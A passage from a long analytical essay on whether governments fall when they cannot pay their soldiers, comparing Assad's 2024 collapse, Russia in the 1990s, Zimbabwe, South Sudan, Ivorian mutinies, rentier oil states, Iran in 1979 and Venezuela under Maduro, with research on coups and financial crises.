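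Money alone could have saved Najibullah only if it had arrived before January and commanders had believed that more was coming. The sum could have been far smaller than $2–6 billion. Giustozzi cites a claim that Turkey gave the northern movement $10 million in 1992, of which $6 million went to Dostum. If a few million dollars mattered to Dostum, who had tens of thousands of soldiers, a modest foreign donor might have kept him loyal for some months. India and Iran did give the government some aid after August 1991. By late March even a large sum would probably have been too late, because Kabul no longer controlled the northern forces and the president no longer meant to stay.

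### What Assad's soldiers earned

The wages of Assad's soldiers had been losing value for more than a decade, though no foreign government cut off his payroll on a particular date. The pound fell from about 47 to the dollar before the civil war began in 2011 to roughly 15,000 by late 2024, so a wage that never rose would have kept about 0.3 percent of its dollar value. The government raised military pay several times, but prices rose much faster. It had lost its main oil fields to Kurdish-led forces and relied on crude from Iran, much of it supplied on credit.

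One Syrian soldier told Reuters that he earned $40 a month and was hungry. He said that people stole the sugar, ghee and oil meant for his unit, and that the men sometimes ate almost nothing but bulgur for four or five days. The interview appears in Vandavasi's *Why didn't Assad's army fight for him*. This is one man's wage, and career officers presumably earned more. But *Abandoned, Corrupt and Demoralized*, a summary of Reuters' reporting, also describes military pay falling behind hyperinflation while rumours spread of the fortunes Assad's circle was making.

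Some Syrian soldiers never received their wages because officers sent them home and collected the salaries themselves. Officers also took bribes to excuse soldiers from duty. Farhan al-Khouli, a 23-year-old conscript, told Reuters that his outpost near the rebel-held city of Idlib should have had nine soldiers but had three, one of whom his superiors did not trust with a gun (*How Assad's army collapsed in Syria*, carried by Citizen Digital).

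Afghan militia leaders had also profited from soldiers who existed only on the payroll, and Najibullah's government provoked a revolt when it tried to stop the practice. Assad's government let it continue, so an outpost like Khouli's had three soldiers while the treasury paid for nine. This gave his officers good reason to stay loyal as long as nobody attacked.

On 4 December, a week into the rebel offensive, Assad announced a 50 percent pay rise for career soldiers. Muhsen AlMustafa, a researcher on the Syrian military, said in Enab Baladi's *11 days end 53 years* that this was only an attempt to lift the morale of an army that Assad no longer had time to rebuild. A pay rise is worth little to a soldier who doubts that the government will still exist on payday. It would also have increased the income of officers who kept absent soldiers' wages. An officer who kept the wages of six men earning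 $40 each would collect $240 a month, or $360 if all six received the rise.

### How the army dissolved in eleven days

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist movement and the main rebel group, attacked on 27 November. The army went on full alert on 28 November, and Aleppo fell the next day without a major fight. Units there had no clear plan, according to security sources quoted by Firstpost. Their commanders told them to make their own plan or fall back towards Homs, more than 150 kilometres to the south.

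On 1 December, after another post fell without resistance, the government threatened to punish soldiers who refused to fight. Soldiers kept leaving. Ynetnews' *Corruption and dependence on Iran and Hezbollah* describes many changing into civilian clothes and going home. The rebels took Hama on 5 December and entered Damascus three days later.

More than a dozen servicemen gave similar accounts in EMEA Tribune's *The implosion of Assad's army*. Generals stopped answering their radios, unknown voices gave orders over walkie-talkies, and frightening rumours spread. The men said their superiors had betrayed them. Soldiers who fled have a reason to blame their generals, but the accounts agree on how quickly the chain of command broke down.

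Conscripts had little wish to fight. In *The Syrian army's collapse as told by the soldiers who fled*, al-Aswad interviewed men who had dodged checkpoints or invented excuses to avoid battle, including one who threw off his uniform and went home half-naked. New Lines Magazine's *The Disintegration of Assad's Army* describes thousands of soldiers on the roads in the rain before dawn on 8 December. Many had not eaten for days. Vegetable sellers with trucks asked huge sums to drive them a few miles, and the soldiers had no money.

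In Afghanistan, Dostum took a whole army with him when he left Najibullah. Najibullah had paid commanders who had their own territory and could go on feeding their men after they left him. In Syria, by contrast, Assad's officers had been robbing their men, so few soldiers had any reason to follow them to a new side, and most wanted to get home.

### Exhaustion and absent allies

Khouli joined the army at 19 for 18 months of compulsory service and was still in it at 23. Men like him were tired as well as poor, and higher pay would not have shortened their service. Carnegie Endowment (2024) attributes the army's decline to poor living standards, stolen pay, dismal food, and the transfer of tens of thousands of officers and soldiers to the reserves. All of these alienated the Alawites, Assad's own religious minority and the source of many of his soldiers.

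Belhadj Klaz (2024), in *The Collapse of the Syrian Regime*, blames the intelligence services, arguing that they had broken up the army from within. This would help explain why an army that outnumbered the rebels on paper could not organize a defence. It is at least partly compatible with the explanation from low pay, because divided commands made theft easier and poor men had more reason to leave.

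The absence of Assad's allies is a stronger rival explanation for his fall. In 2015, when a soldier's wage bought much more than it did in 2024, Assad was losing ground until Russia gave him air support. Iranian officers, allied militias and Hezbollah did much of the fighting on the ground. By late 2024, Russia was occupied with the war in Ukraine, and Hezbollah had just fought a ruinous war with Israel. Iran International's *Syrian army caved after Iran, militia forces quit the fight* (2024) describes an army that was weakened by low pay and corruption and collapsed once its Iranian-backed allies left.

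The army's survival on poor wages after the front lines settled in 2020 is weak evidence that pay was not decisive, because no rebel force mounted a major offensive against it in those years. An outpost with three men can hold a quiet line for a long time. Low pay and theft had probably emptied the army well before November 2024, but nobody knew how badly until the rebels attacked and the foreign fighters failed to come.

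Assad's best-treated units, the well-trained and loyal forces around Damascus, did not fight for the capital or the Alawite coast. One analyst quoted by the Carnegie Endowment concludes that somebody had decided they should not. These units had suffered less from poor pay than most conscripts, so an order from above or a collapse of confidence after Aleppo fell seems a more likely reason than hunger.

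Paying the Syrian army decent wages would not have cost much. It had about 130,000 people in 2020, and at $40 a month each, their pay comes to about $62 million a year. A monthly wage of $200 would have cost $312 million a year, which was large for the Syrian treasury but manageable for Iran, which had already spent billions of dollars keeping Assad in power.

Higher pay would have made a difference only if it had begun years before the attack and gone directly to the soldiers, bypassing the officers who were stealing their wages. Assad would also have needed to discharge conscripts on time and replace commanders who profited from unfilled posts. A better-paid army might then have held Homs for several weeks, long enough for Russia and Iran to decide whether to rescue him again. It would still have lacked most of the allies who had won his earlier battles, and the army had been losing without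 them in 2015.

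## Governments that stopped paying their soldiers and survived

Some rulers have owed their troops months of wages and stayed in power. Boris Yeltsin did so in Russia for much of the 1990s, Robert Mugabe survived something similar in Zimbabwe in 2008, and Salva Kiir is doing so in South Sudan now. These cases get less attention than familiar ones such as that of Assad, whose poorly paid army deserted him.

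### Russia in the 1990s

The Russian government fell behind with military pay soon after it took over the Soviet army. By the mid-1990s officers often waited two or three months for their wages, and sometimes longer. In July 1998 Alexander Lebed, a retired general who governed the Siberian region of Krasnoyarsk, complained to the prime minister that officers at a nuclear missile base had gone five months without pay. He offered, perhaps as a joke, to feed them if his region could have the missiles. That same month a major drove a tank into the square of a garrison town near Nizhny Novgorod to demand his wages. Civilian pay was late too, and at the worst point in 1998 about two thirds of Russian workers were owed wages. The total came to more than 80 billion roubles, most of it owed by companies.

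These arrears were partly a result of policy. The Russian government brought inflation down from about 2,500 percent in 1992 to 11 percent in 1997 by printing less money. It collected too little tax to cover its budget, so it did not make some of the payments it had promised. Unlike Mobutu's soldiers, who were paid in banknotes that shops refused, Russian officers were owed money that still had value.

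The Russian government also put its lenders ahead of its soldiers, whereas the French crown in 1788 had protected soldiers' pay and made its lenders wait. In mid-1996 Russia was paying investors more than 100 percent a year on short-term treasury bills while its officers went unpaid. It defaulted on those bills in August 1998. Prices rose by 38 percent in September alone, so a wage paid a month late lost more than a quarter of its value.

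Housing was a major reason officers stayed in the army. Many lived in military flats, and an officer who resigned could lose his home and his place in the queue for a permanent one, and might have trouble collecting his back pay. Bases still provided some food, clinics and schools, and regional governors sometimes sent supplies. Many officers worked second jobs as guards or drivers, and some hired out their conscripts as labourers. Conscripts earned almost nothing even when the state paid on time, so they had less to lose from arrears than their officers did.

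Lev Rokhlin, a general who chaired the parliament's defence committee, tried to organize the discontent. In 1997 he founded a movement in support of the army and openly called for Yeltsin to go. He attracted retired officers and much publicity, but no regiment marched for him, and he was shot dead at his country house in July 1998. Serving officers had several reasons to stay out. Their tradition of leaving politics to civilians had survived 1991, and they had seen how dangerous a political fight could be in October 1993, when Yeltsin had tanks shell the parliament. They could also vote against the government or sue it for their wages, and many did. Yeltsin meanwhile built up his own security service and the interior ministry's troops, which would have made a coup harder.

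Yeltsin still lost the war against separatists in Chechnya between 1994 and 1996, because his troops were badly trained and supplied and some sold weapons to the enemy. But the Chechens could not march on Moscow, and no neighbour would invade Russia as Rwanda had invaded Zaire, because Russia had nuclear weapons. Yeltsin resigned on the last day of 1999, ill and unpopular, and handed power to his chosen successor. Rising oil prices soon helped the government pay most of what it owed its soldiers.

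### Zimbabwe in 2008

Zimbabwean soldiers suffered mainly from the collapse of their real pay. By mid-November 2008 prices were doubling roughly every day, so wages left in a bank for a week lost more than 99 percent of their value. Soldiers often had to leave them there because banks were short of notes and limited withdrawals. In late November and early December, soldiers who had been unable to withdraw their money attacked currency traders and looted shops in the capital, Harare. Police and military police dispersed them, the army court-martialled some of them, and the central bank raised the withdrawal limit. Another mutiny, in January 2009, also involved banditry.

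Earlier that year, in March, Mugabe had lost the first round of the presidential election to Morgan Tsvangirai. Military commanders then directed a campaign of violence that drove Tsvangirai out of the June run-off. Inflation had already wiped out most of the value of soldiers' wages, but the commanders did not live on theirs. Many had received farms that the government seized from white owners after 2000, and others had posts in state companies. They stood to lose these, and possibly to face trial, if the opposition took over.

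Ordinary soldiers also made money from diamonds. In late 2008 the army seized the Marange diamond fields in eastern Zimbabwe, killing perhaps 200 miners. Human rights investigators later reported that commanders rotated units through the fields so that more soldiers could profit.

None of this would have fed the whole army for long, and a political deal ended the pay crisis. Mugabe and Tsvangirai had agreed in September 2008 to share power. The government allowed people to trade in foreign currency in January 2009, and the unity government took office in February with Tsvangirai as prime minister. Its finance minister, Tendai Biti of the opposition, gave every state employee, including soldiers, an allowance of $100 a month. The opposition was therefore helping to pay the army that had just beaten its supporters. Mugabe kept the presidency and his hold on the military.

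Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe in November 2017, nine years after the worst collapse in soldiers' pay, because its commanders feared that his wife would succeed him. By then soldiers were receiving American dollars, although sometimes late.

### South Sudan since 2024

South Sudan gets around 90 percent of its government revenue from oil, which it exports by pipeline through Sudan. In February 2024, during Sudan's civil war, the larger of its two pipelines ruptured, cutting off most of its exports. The government was already paying wages late, and it fell much further behind. Oil began to flow again in 2025, but the government did not catch up on wages.

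By July 2026 the government was offering to pay one month of what it owed. *Public urge government to pay at least six months of salary arrears* (Mapal, 2026) reported calls for it to pay between six months and a year of arrears to civil servants and the "organized forces", which include services such as the police. In August a ministerial committee told the finance ministry to start paying salaries again but gave no timetable (Chang, 2026, *Economic committee directs Finance Ministry to resume paying public salaries*). Payments began on 24 August. The army came first, followed by the other armed services and then civil servants (Atem, 2026, *Government begins salary payments for public sector workers*).

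The state still owed soldiers money even though it paid them first. The tax authority collected 138 billion South Sudanese pounds in the first half of October, and an activist quoted in *Govt urged to prioritise salary arrears after SSP 138 billion tax revenue* (Chang, 2026) asked the government to spend it on civil servants' salaries and soldiers' wages. *Civil servants still await salaries despite government payment directive* (Lasuba, 2026) reports that some civil servants were queuing at banks for hours and leaving with nothing.

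A presidential adviser, Joseph Ngere Paciko, boasted in November that South Sudanese civil servants kept coming to work after months and even years without salaries. In a neighbouring country, he said, three months without pay would mean "fire all over the place". Chang (2026), in *Three months without pay would bring fire in neighbouring countries*, reports that he also said people often paid their daily expenses out of their own pockets and did not enjoy it. He thought they stayed because they hoped to live better one day. They may also expect to lose their back pay if they leave.

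Soldiers in South Sudan have other ways to live. Units take money at roadblocks, and many soldiers farm, keep cattle or depend on relatives. The government has long used the payroll to buy peace, bringing former rebels and militias into the state's forces through successive deals. The 2015 budget provided for 465,041 government personnel, over 85 percent of them in security-related jobs, according to allAfrica's *Serving a State That Couldn't Pay* (2026). That is roughly 395,000 people, some of whom probably existed only on paper. Many soldiers owe their positions to a commander from their own community, which makes it hard for soldiers in different units to act together. Kiir also frequently dismisses senior officers. In March 2025 he detained his main rival, Riek Machar, who is now on trial, and Uganda sent troops to protect the capital.

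South Sudan's own history suggests that Kiir should worry. The government shut down its oil production in January 2012 during a dispute with Sudan and spent the next year cutting its budget. In December 2013 the presidential guard split and a civil war began. Oil revenue had started to return by then, and the quarrel between Kiir and Machar would have been dangerous anyway, but the government had less money to share out among their followers.

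The salary crisis continued into early December 2026. Lasuba (2026), in *Beyond unpaid salaries*, quotes two economic commentators from a podcast who blame both weak revenue collection and officials who ignore budget law. If they are right, more oil money will not necessarily reach the soldiers. Radio Tamazuj's opinion article *Unpaid salaries threaten SPLM's political survival* (2026) warns that the ruling party may not survive the arrears. The party is still in power, though fighting has returned to parts of the country and Kiir's survival depends partly on Ugandan soldiers.

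### What a mutiny costs

Yeltsin, Mugabe and Kiir all put off paying, but the government of Côte d'Ivoire paid in 2017, at great expense. On 6 January soldiers seized Bouaké, the second largest city, and demanded bonuses, higher pay and better living conditions. Many were former rebels from the civil war that had ended in 2011, and they had been promised some of the money years before. The revolt spread to several other cities, and the defence minister made a deal on 7 January.

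Special forces then mutinied in February because the deal had left them out. In May thousands of soldiers took to the streets after their spokesman announced that they would give up the rest of the money. Another mutiny over bonuses followed in December. The government eventually promised about 8,500 soldiers the equivalent of $19,000 each, or roughly $160 million in total. Each soldier's share was more than 13 times the average annual income of about $1,400. President Alassane Ouattara stayed in office.

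In December 1999 about 50 soldiers in Abidjan protested over unpaid bonuses from a peacekeeping mission. Negotiations failed, and the protest turned into a coup that removed an earlier president, Henri Konan Bédié. Paying the bonuses might not have saved him, because his government had other enemies.

Maggie Dwyer, who has interviewed former mutineers across West Africa, wrote in The Monkey Cage (2017) that governments usually give in because paying mutineers is easier than dealing with their deeper complaint, which is usually that senior officers are stealing from them. Most mutinies involve no direct violence, but mutineers put pressure on governments by taking over road junctions or airports, talking to the press and making people fear something worse. Paying them leaves the deeper complaint unresolved, and other units learn that mutiny works.

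Peacekeeping makes this suspicion worse. When Dwyer described the problem in Good Authority, the United Nations was paying governments $1,028 a month for each soldier. Governments kept part of it for equipment and training, and soldiers rarely knew how much. One man from Sierra Leone believed his country received $1,225 for him, of which he got $400. Dwyer found 12 mutinies linked to peacekeeping in nine African countries since the early 1990s. Two of them, in Gambia, contributed to a coup in 1994. Peacekeepers could be angry even if their government was solvent and paid their ordinary wages on time.

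### Do mutinies lead to coups?

Dwyer counted 71 mutinies in West and Central Africa between 1960 and 2014. Schiel, Powell and Faulkner, in *Mutiny in Africa, 1950-2018*, covered the whole continent and found 159, excluding desertions, police revolts and protests by former soldiers. Only eight of the 159, or 5 percent, grew into a coup attempt. Five of those eight, or about 3 percent of all the mutinies, removed the ruler, in Burkina Faso in 1983, Sierra Leone in 1992, Côte d'Ivoire in 1999, Madagascar in 2009 and Mali in 2012.

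A mutiny could also be a warning of a later coup. Schiel and colleagues tested this with a statistical model that uses monthly data on every African country and controls for income, growth, regime type and period. They estimated the annual chance of a coup attempt at about 2.1 percent one year after a mutiny and 1 percent after ten years. But countries with recent mutinies have often had recent coups too, and once the model includes the time since the last coup attempt, the link with mutinies is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). The link may still be real, since 159 events are not many for separating the effect of a mutiny from that of an earlier coup. Past coups do not help to predict mutinies.

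These numbers cover only soldiers who had already revolted. They exclude unpaid soldiers who grumbled, deserted or robbed travellers, as well as the garrisons that fled from Kabila in Zaire. We can therefore infer little from the 5 percent figure about the other ways an unpaid army can fail its ruler.

### Military budgets as protection money

The Ivorian soldiers got their money by frightening the government. Collier and Hoeffler (2006), in *Grand Extortion*, compare this kind of pressure to a protection racket and work out when it should succeed. Suppose each officer brings a small risk r of a coup, so that the total risk is roughly r times military spending M. If nobody makes threats, the government's best level of spending is

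M* = (b − β − αr)/c

where b is the initial benefit of defence, c is how quickly that benefit tails off, β is the value of whatever else the money could buy, and α is how much the government fears a coup. Spending falls as r rises, because every extra officer is another possible plotter.

Now let the officers threaten the government together. They demand that spending rise by a proportion t, and say that otherwise the coup risk will rise by a larger proportion z. The most they can get is the t at which giving in costs the government as much as refusing:

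α(z − t)r = cM*t²/2

Suppose the officers could double the risk of a coup, so z = 1. In a country where cM*/(2αr), the cost of overspending relative to the fear of a coup, equals 12, they can extract a 25 percent increase. In a second country, where it equals 2, they can extract 50 percent. But a threat may lead the government to purge them. If only an increase of more than 30 percent is worth that danger, officers will make their demand in the second country but not in the first.

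Collier and Hoeffler tested the prediction that military spending falls as coup risk rises in fairly safe countries, but increases with it in dangerous ones. They used data on successful coups worldwide and an African list of 145 plots, 109 failed attempts and 82 successful coups. Because spending may also affect coup risk, they used influences such as neighbouring countries' military budgets to separate the two effects. With the other factors at their average values, the risk of a successful coup was 1.57 percent a year, and halving income per head raised it by about a third. Governments cut military spending as the risk rose to about 9 percent and increased it beyond that point. African governments generally spent more when the risk was higher, and higher spending made successful coups less likely.

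The results fit the idea of extortion, but the two economists mention another possible explanation. A frightened ruler may spend more on rival forces that watch each other, as Mobutu did with his guard. Military budgets are also a poor guide to soldiers' pay, because officers can extort an increase and keep it from the privates, who start most mutinies. The study therefore helps explain why rulers look after commanders, as Mugabe did, but it cannot show what happens when the lower ranks go unpaid.

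### Economic crises and the fall of autocracies

Research on economic crises covers many more governments, though it rarely records whether their soldiers were paid. In Pavlova (2021), in *Authoritarian Regimes and Financial Crises*, only 18 percent of the financial crises in autocracies between 1960 and 2010 coincided with a regime collapse. Crises nonetheless made collapse more likely. In a sample of 97 countries with 341 crises, the yearly rates of regime change were:

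| Situation | Regimes that changed each year |
|---|---|
| No financial crisis | 3.8% |
| Currency crisis | 8.1% |
| Government debt crisis | 9.6% |
| Banking crisis | 11.5% |

Debt crises lasted almost four years on average. If the yearly rate stayed at 9.6 percent, a regime would have about a one in three chance of falling during a typical debt crisis, compared with about one in seven over an equally long quiet period. These figures do not adjust for the other troubles that countries with debt crises tend to have, or for the possibility that investors pull out their money because they expect a government to fall. Currency crises had the weakest connection with regime change, and autocracies that responded by restricting the movement of money abroad were more likely to survive.

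Krishnarajan (2018), in *Economic Crisis and Regime Breakdown*, found earlier research almost evenly split on whether economic crises bring governments down, partly, he thinks, because researchers have lumped different kinds of crisis together. When he reran an influential study of coup attempts with better measures of crisis, long slumps and high inflation mattered more than debt, banking and currency crises. His results seem to contradict Pavlova's figures, but he studied coup attempts and she studied changes of regime. Her raw rates also do not separate the effect of a default from that of the slump that often comes with it.

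His ranking makes sense if soldiers' pay matters, because inflation and long slumps hurt soldiers' households, whereas a default on foreign bonds may not. But the same hardships also lead civilians to protest, so the ranking is equally compatible with soldiers' pay playing no part. Rulers who stayed in power through severe recessions include Omar Bongo in Gabon, Augusto Pinochet in Chile and Mobutu between 1975 and 1983.

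State collapse is rarer and more extreme than the fall of a regime. Lambach, Johais and Bayer (2020), in *Militarization, factionalism and political transitions*, define it as at least six months in which a state cannot make and enforce rules, control violence or collect taxes. They compared 15 collapses between 1960 and 2007 with 15 similar fragile states that survived a crisis in roughly the same period. Falling government revenue coincided with the presence of armed political groups in eight of the collapses, including Somalia and Georgia in 1991, but in none of the surviving states.

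Revenue did not have this effect by itself, and none of the conditions tested was present in all 15 collapses. Zaire in 1996 fits a different combination, extreme poverty and an old local kingdom that covered only part of the country. With 15 cases and several conditions to combine, some of the patterns may be due to chance. An organized armed rival is still a plausible additional condition. Yeltsin had none outside Chechnya, and Mugabe's opponent led a political party. Kiir has armed rivals, which makes his arrears more dangerous than Yeltsin's or Mugabe's.

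### How often do arrears end a regime?

Histories of revolutions often feature unpaid soldiers, partly because historians choose governments that fell and then look for causes. Suppose that 100 governments fall behind on their soldiers' pay and ten of them lose power, while another 900 pay on time and ten of those also lose power. Half of the 20 fallen governments had unpaid soldiers, so a historian who studies only those 20 may well conclude that arrears are usually fatal, even though 90 of the 100 governments with arrears survived.

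Arrears could still matter in this example, since 10 percent of the governments that owed their soldiers money fell, compared with about 1 percent of those that paid. To measure the danger, a researcher would need a list of all the governments that fell behind, with dates and amounts, and a comparable list of those that did not. None of the studies of mutinies, coups and crises described here includes such lists. Russia, Zimbabwe and South Sudan cannot be used to estimate the danger because they were chosen because their governments survived.

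Even a complete list of cases could be misleading. Rulers who believe their soldiers would overthrow them probably find the money somehow, so those who let arrears build up may be the ones with the least to fear, which would make arrears look safer than they are. But newspapers report mutinies and ignore garrisons that wait quietly, which makes arrears look more dangerous than they are.

The available figures support only a rough guess at how likely such a government is to survive. About 3 percent of African mutinies removed a ruler, but an unpaid army can also bring a government down in other ways. Nearly 10 percent of autocracies in a debt crisis changed regime each year. If long arrears are about as dangerous as a debt crisis, a government that owes its soldiers several months' pay will probably still be in office a year later. But at 10 percent a year, the chance of falling within six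 years is 47 percent. Mobutu lasted almost six years after his paratroopers first looted Kinshasa.

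## Oil states: rulers who need few taxpayers but still need soldiers

South Sudan's president, Salva Kiir, can leave civil servants unpaid for months partly because they bring in so little of the government's revenue. Most of it comes from oil, which a small workforce pumps and foreigners buy. A state that gets most of its income from sources like this, or from foreign aid, is called a *rentier state*. Its ruler needs few taxpayers or tax collectors, but needs soldiers as much as any other ruler.

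### Rentier theory

The economist Hossein Mahdavy developed the idea of the rentier state in 1970, mostly from the case of Iran. Hazem Beblawi, an Egyptian banker who later became prime minister, defined it more precisely in *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987). In a rentier state, he wrote, rent dominates the economy and comes from abroad, only a few people generate it, and the government receives most of it. The Arab oil states of the 1980s fitted this definition well, since oil supplied more than 90 percent of their budget revenue and employed only 2 or 3 percent of their workers.

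Beblawi insisted that the rent come from abroad because rent that citizens pay each other only redistributes income that someone at home still has to produce. Payments from foreign buyers can support a whole country that produces little else. His co-editor, Giacomo Luciani, distinguished production states from allocation states (Beblawi and Luciani 1987). A production state relies on taxes, so it needs a growing economy and taxpayers who cooperate. An allocation state mainly decides who gets the income from abroad.

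People who pay taxes tend to want a say in how the government spends the money. The French crown had to call the Estates-General because it needed new taxes, but a ruler with enough oil does not need to ask for taxes. In the early 1950s the ruler of Kuwait began buying land from leading families at prices that bore little relation to its value, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates later did the same. Most citizens who wanted a government job could get one. According to Beblawi, civil servants usually thought their main duty was to be in the office during working hours.

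Oil revenue also pays for armies. Perlo-Freeman (2015), in *Oil, Arms, and Corruption*, pointed out that 13 of the 20 countries that spent more than 4 percent of GDP on their armed forces in 2014 had oil, including all of the top seven. Fourteen of the 20 were also at war or had been recently, so oil was not the only reason for the high spending. Rulers must still bargain with their officers, who have weapons, even when oil revenue means they no longer have to bargain with taxpayers.

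### Does oil keep rulers in power?

The political scientist Benjamin Smith found that among 107 developing countries between 1960 and 1999, oil-rich regimes lasted longer, even after he allowed for how repressive they were. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviewed the later research and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable.

In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the claim that oil keeps countries from becoming democracies. They found no sign of this when they compared each country with itself over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. They used this method because comparisons between countries can mislead. Oil-rich dictatorships might have been dictatorships anyway, and a badly governed country may depend on oil because it has developed nothing else.

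In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross reran the analysis on the same data and found that the answer depended on the period. No country pumped oil before 1860, and as late as 1949 only four produced at least $100 worth per person. Until the 1970s, a few international companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalized the industry or forced better contracts on the companies. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so more than twice as often, or five times as often if only countries with at least $500 of oil per person count as producers.

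This reply is convincing, and Lall reached the same conclusion in 2017 after using statistical methods to fill gaps in the data. The reply also suggests that oil protects a ruler only if the ruler, and not a foreign company, receives the money.

A dictator can also lose power to another dictator, which matters more for a study of soldiers than a transition to democracy does. *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (Wright, Frantz and Geddes 2013) separates the two outcomes in 114 countries between 1947 and 2007. It also separates each country's average oil income from changes in that income over time.

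| Comparison | Risk of becoming a democracy | Risk of takeover by rival autocrats |
|---|---|---|
| A country with more oil on average | Lower | No clear difference |
| The same country when its oil income is higher than usual | No clear difference | Lower |

Rival autocrats took over in 2.4 percent of the years in the sample. Wright and colleagues estimate that doubling a country's oil income reduces the odds of such a takeover by about a fifth. Political trouble can reduce oil production, so they also used the size of a country's reserves five years earlier to predict its oil income. This method's estimate of the effect was slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant.

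They also found that dictatorships spend more on their armed forces when oil income rises, and they suggest that this deters coups. That seems plausible, since coups usually come from inside the army. But as with Collier and Hoeffler's figures, military budgets could have grown without soldiers being paid better.

### When the oil price falls

A fall in oil income seems to endanger rulers only modestly. Estimates by Wright and colleagues suggest that a rise in oil income protects them. If the effect also works in reverse, halving a country's oil income would raise the yearly risk of takeover by rival autocrats from 2.4 percent to about 3 percent. Smith found that the oil price collapse of the 1980s brought more protests in the states most dependent on oil but had no significant effect on whether their regimes survived. He thinks rulers who had built parties and alliances before the oil money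 arrived could rely on them when it shrank.

The Gulf monarchies all survived that decade, partly because they had savings to spend. Algeria did worse. Its economy slumped after 1986, and in October 1988 the army killed hundreds of rioters. The government then allowed other parties to compete. When Islamists were about to win the election, the army cancelled it and forced out the president in January 1992. The soldiers who removed him had obeyed his orders to shoot, but they disagreed with him over whether to let the Islamists win. Cheap oil and the loss of foreign credit weakened the Soviet government, but Yeltsin brought it down by seizing its revenue.

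In September 2016, after two years of low oil prices, Saudi Arabia, a rich rentier state, cut ministers' salaries by a fifth and cancelled many allowances for state employees, but exempted soldiers fighting on the border with Yemen. Seven months later it restored the allowances and gave the soldiers at the front two months' extra pay.

A permanent loss of oil may be more dangerous to a ruler than a drop in the price, because he can wait for the price to recover. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose output fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the general trend, and by about 20 points among larger producers. Still, a country can become more democratic because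 its ruler made concessions, as Louis XVI did in 1788, and not because he fell.

Rent can also come from sources other than oil. Harvard's Belfer Center argued in May 2026 that predictions of the Middle East's ruin after fossil fuels are probably exaggerated, because the region's governments have repeatedly found new kinds of rent.

### Iran in 1978–1979

Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the shah of Iran, should have been very safe by these standards. Oil income had risen about fourfold after the price increases of 1973–74, and he had spent much of it on his armed forces, which by 1978 had around 400,000 men and a budget of roughly $10 billion a year. The government also held more than $10 billion in foreign reserves.

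Protests against the shah grew throughout 1978. On 8 September soldiers fired into a crowd in Tehran's Jaleh Square, killing dozens. Strikes spread that autumn, and in October about 37,000 oil workers joined them. Production fell from almost 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million within weeks. Many strikers had first asked for better pay and housing. After the government granted much of this, they demanded an end to martial law and the release of political prisoners. In November a new military government forced many of them back to work, but they walked out again in December, and by the end of the month Iran was exporting no oil.

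The shah had little need of taxpayers, but he had become dependent on his oil workers. So few people generate a rentier state's income that a small group can stop it. A tax strike that cut off as much revenue would have needed millions of people.

The strike probably cost the government around $60 million a day, but its reserves could have covered the whole military budget, including weapons, for about a year. It also paid soldiers in rials, which the central bank could print. Strikes by bank staff may have delayed some payments, and the army ran short of fuel, but there is no sign that soldiers' pay fell months behind.

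The army fell apart anyway. Many of its men were conscripts from the same towns as the protesters, and Ruhollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the revolution, urged them to desert. In December soldiers in one Tehran barracks shot their officers at lunch, and by January about a thousand men were deserting every day. The shah left Iran on 16 January, and Khomeini returned on 1 February. On 9 February air force technicians at a base in Tehran mutinied, the Imperial Guard attacked them, and crowds came to their aid and seized weapons. The technicians resented that they could never become officers, though they were not badly paid. On 11 February the commanders declared the army neutral, and the monarchy fell.

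The shah's own decisions explain part of this. He was ill with cancer and unwilling to order killing on a much larger scale. Fearing a coup, he had made his commanders report to him separately, as Mobutu did, so they were badly prepared to act together once he had gone. The state might well have run out of money if the strike had lasted another year, but the soldiers left long before that. Iran in 1979 is strong evidence that pay alone does not keep an army loyal.

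### Venezuela after 2014

Nicolás Maduro, who became president of Venezuela in 2013, ran short of oil revenue. Oil brought in about 95 percent of the country's export earnings. The price fell from around $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016, and output fell too, because the state oil company had invested too little and lost many of its engineers. The government defaulted on its foreign bonds in November 2017. From 2019, American sanctions cut oil sales further. By 2021 the economy had shrunk by roughly three quarters, and hyperinflation had at times reduced an ordinary soldier's monthly pay to a few dollars.

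Maduro could not pay his officers well, so he gave them businesses. In February 2016 he created a military company for mining, oil and gas. That July he put his defence minister, Vladimir Padrino López, in charge of food and medicine supplies. In 2017 he made a National Guard general head of both the oil ministry and the state oil company. Other officers profited from ports, petrol smuggling and illegal gold mines.

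Control of imports was very valuable because the government sold dollars for food imports at 10 bolívars each, while by mid-2016 the street price was about 1,000. An importer who bought $100,000 for 1 million bolívars could recover the whole sum by selling $1,000 on the street, leaving $99,000 to spend on food or steal. Such favours cost the treasury hard currency it badly needed, but they never appeared in the military budget as pay.

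Such privileges also gave officers a reason to fear a change of government, because a new one might prosecute them. In January 2019 the opposition leader Juan Guaidó declared himself interim president and offered an amnesty to soldiers who joined him. More than a thousand crossed into Colombia, most of them from the lower ranks. On 30 April he called for an uprising outside an air base in Caracas, but only a few dozen soldiers appeared, and it failed within a day. Fear of punishment also helped keep the army loyal. United Nations investigators later described how military counterintelligence had tortured officers suspected of plotting. Maduro used both rewards and punishment from the start, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the army's loyalty.

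The generals stood by Maduro again in July 2024, when the opposition published tally sheets showing that he had lost the presidential election by about two to one. American forces finally removed him on 3 January 2026, when they attacked Caracas, seized him and flew him to New York. Cuba said that 32 of its men had died in the raid, so he had evidently relied partly on Cubans for his protection.

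Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over within two days, and Padrino recognized her. Most of the governing group kept power, so the regime did not collapse, although its leader was in an American jail. The United States then took control of Venezuela's oil sales and began to decide how Rodríguez's government could spend the proceeds. Oil revenue had let Maduro and his predecessor rule without relying on taxpayers, but it depended on exports by sea, which a stronger state could control.

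### Iran's uprising of January 2026

The rulers who replaced the shah also relied partly on oil, but they were much poorer. Sanctions forced them to sell it at a discount, mostly to China, and by late 2025 prices in Iran were rising by more than 40 percent a year. At the end of December the rial fell to about 1.4 million to the dollar, and shopkeepers in Tehran closed their shops in protest.

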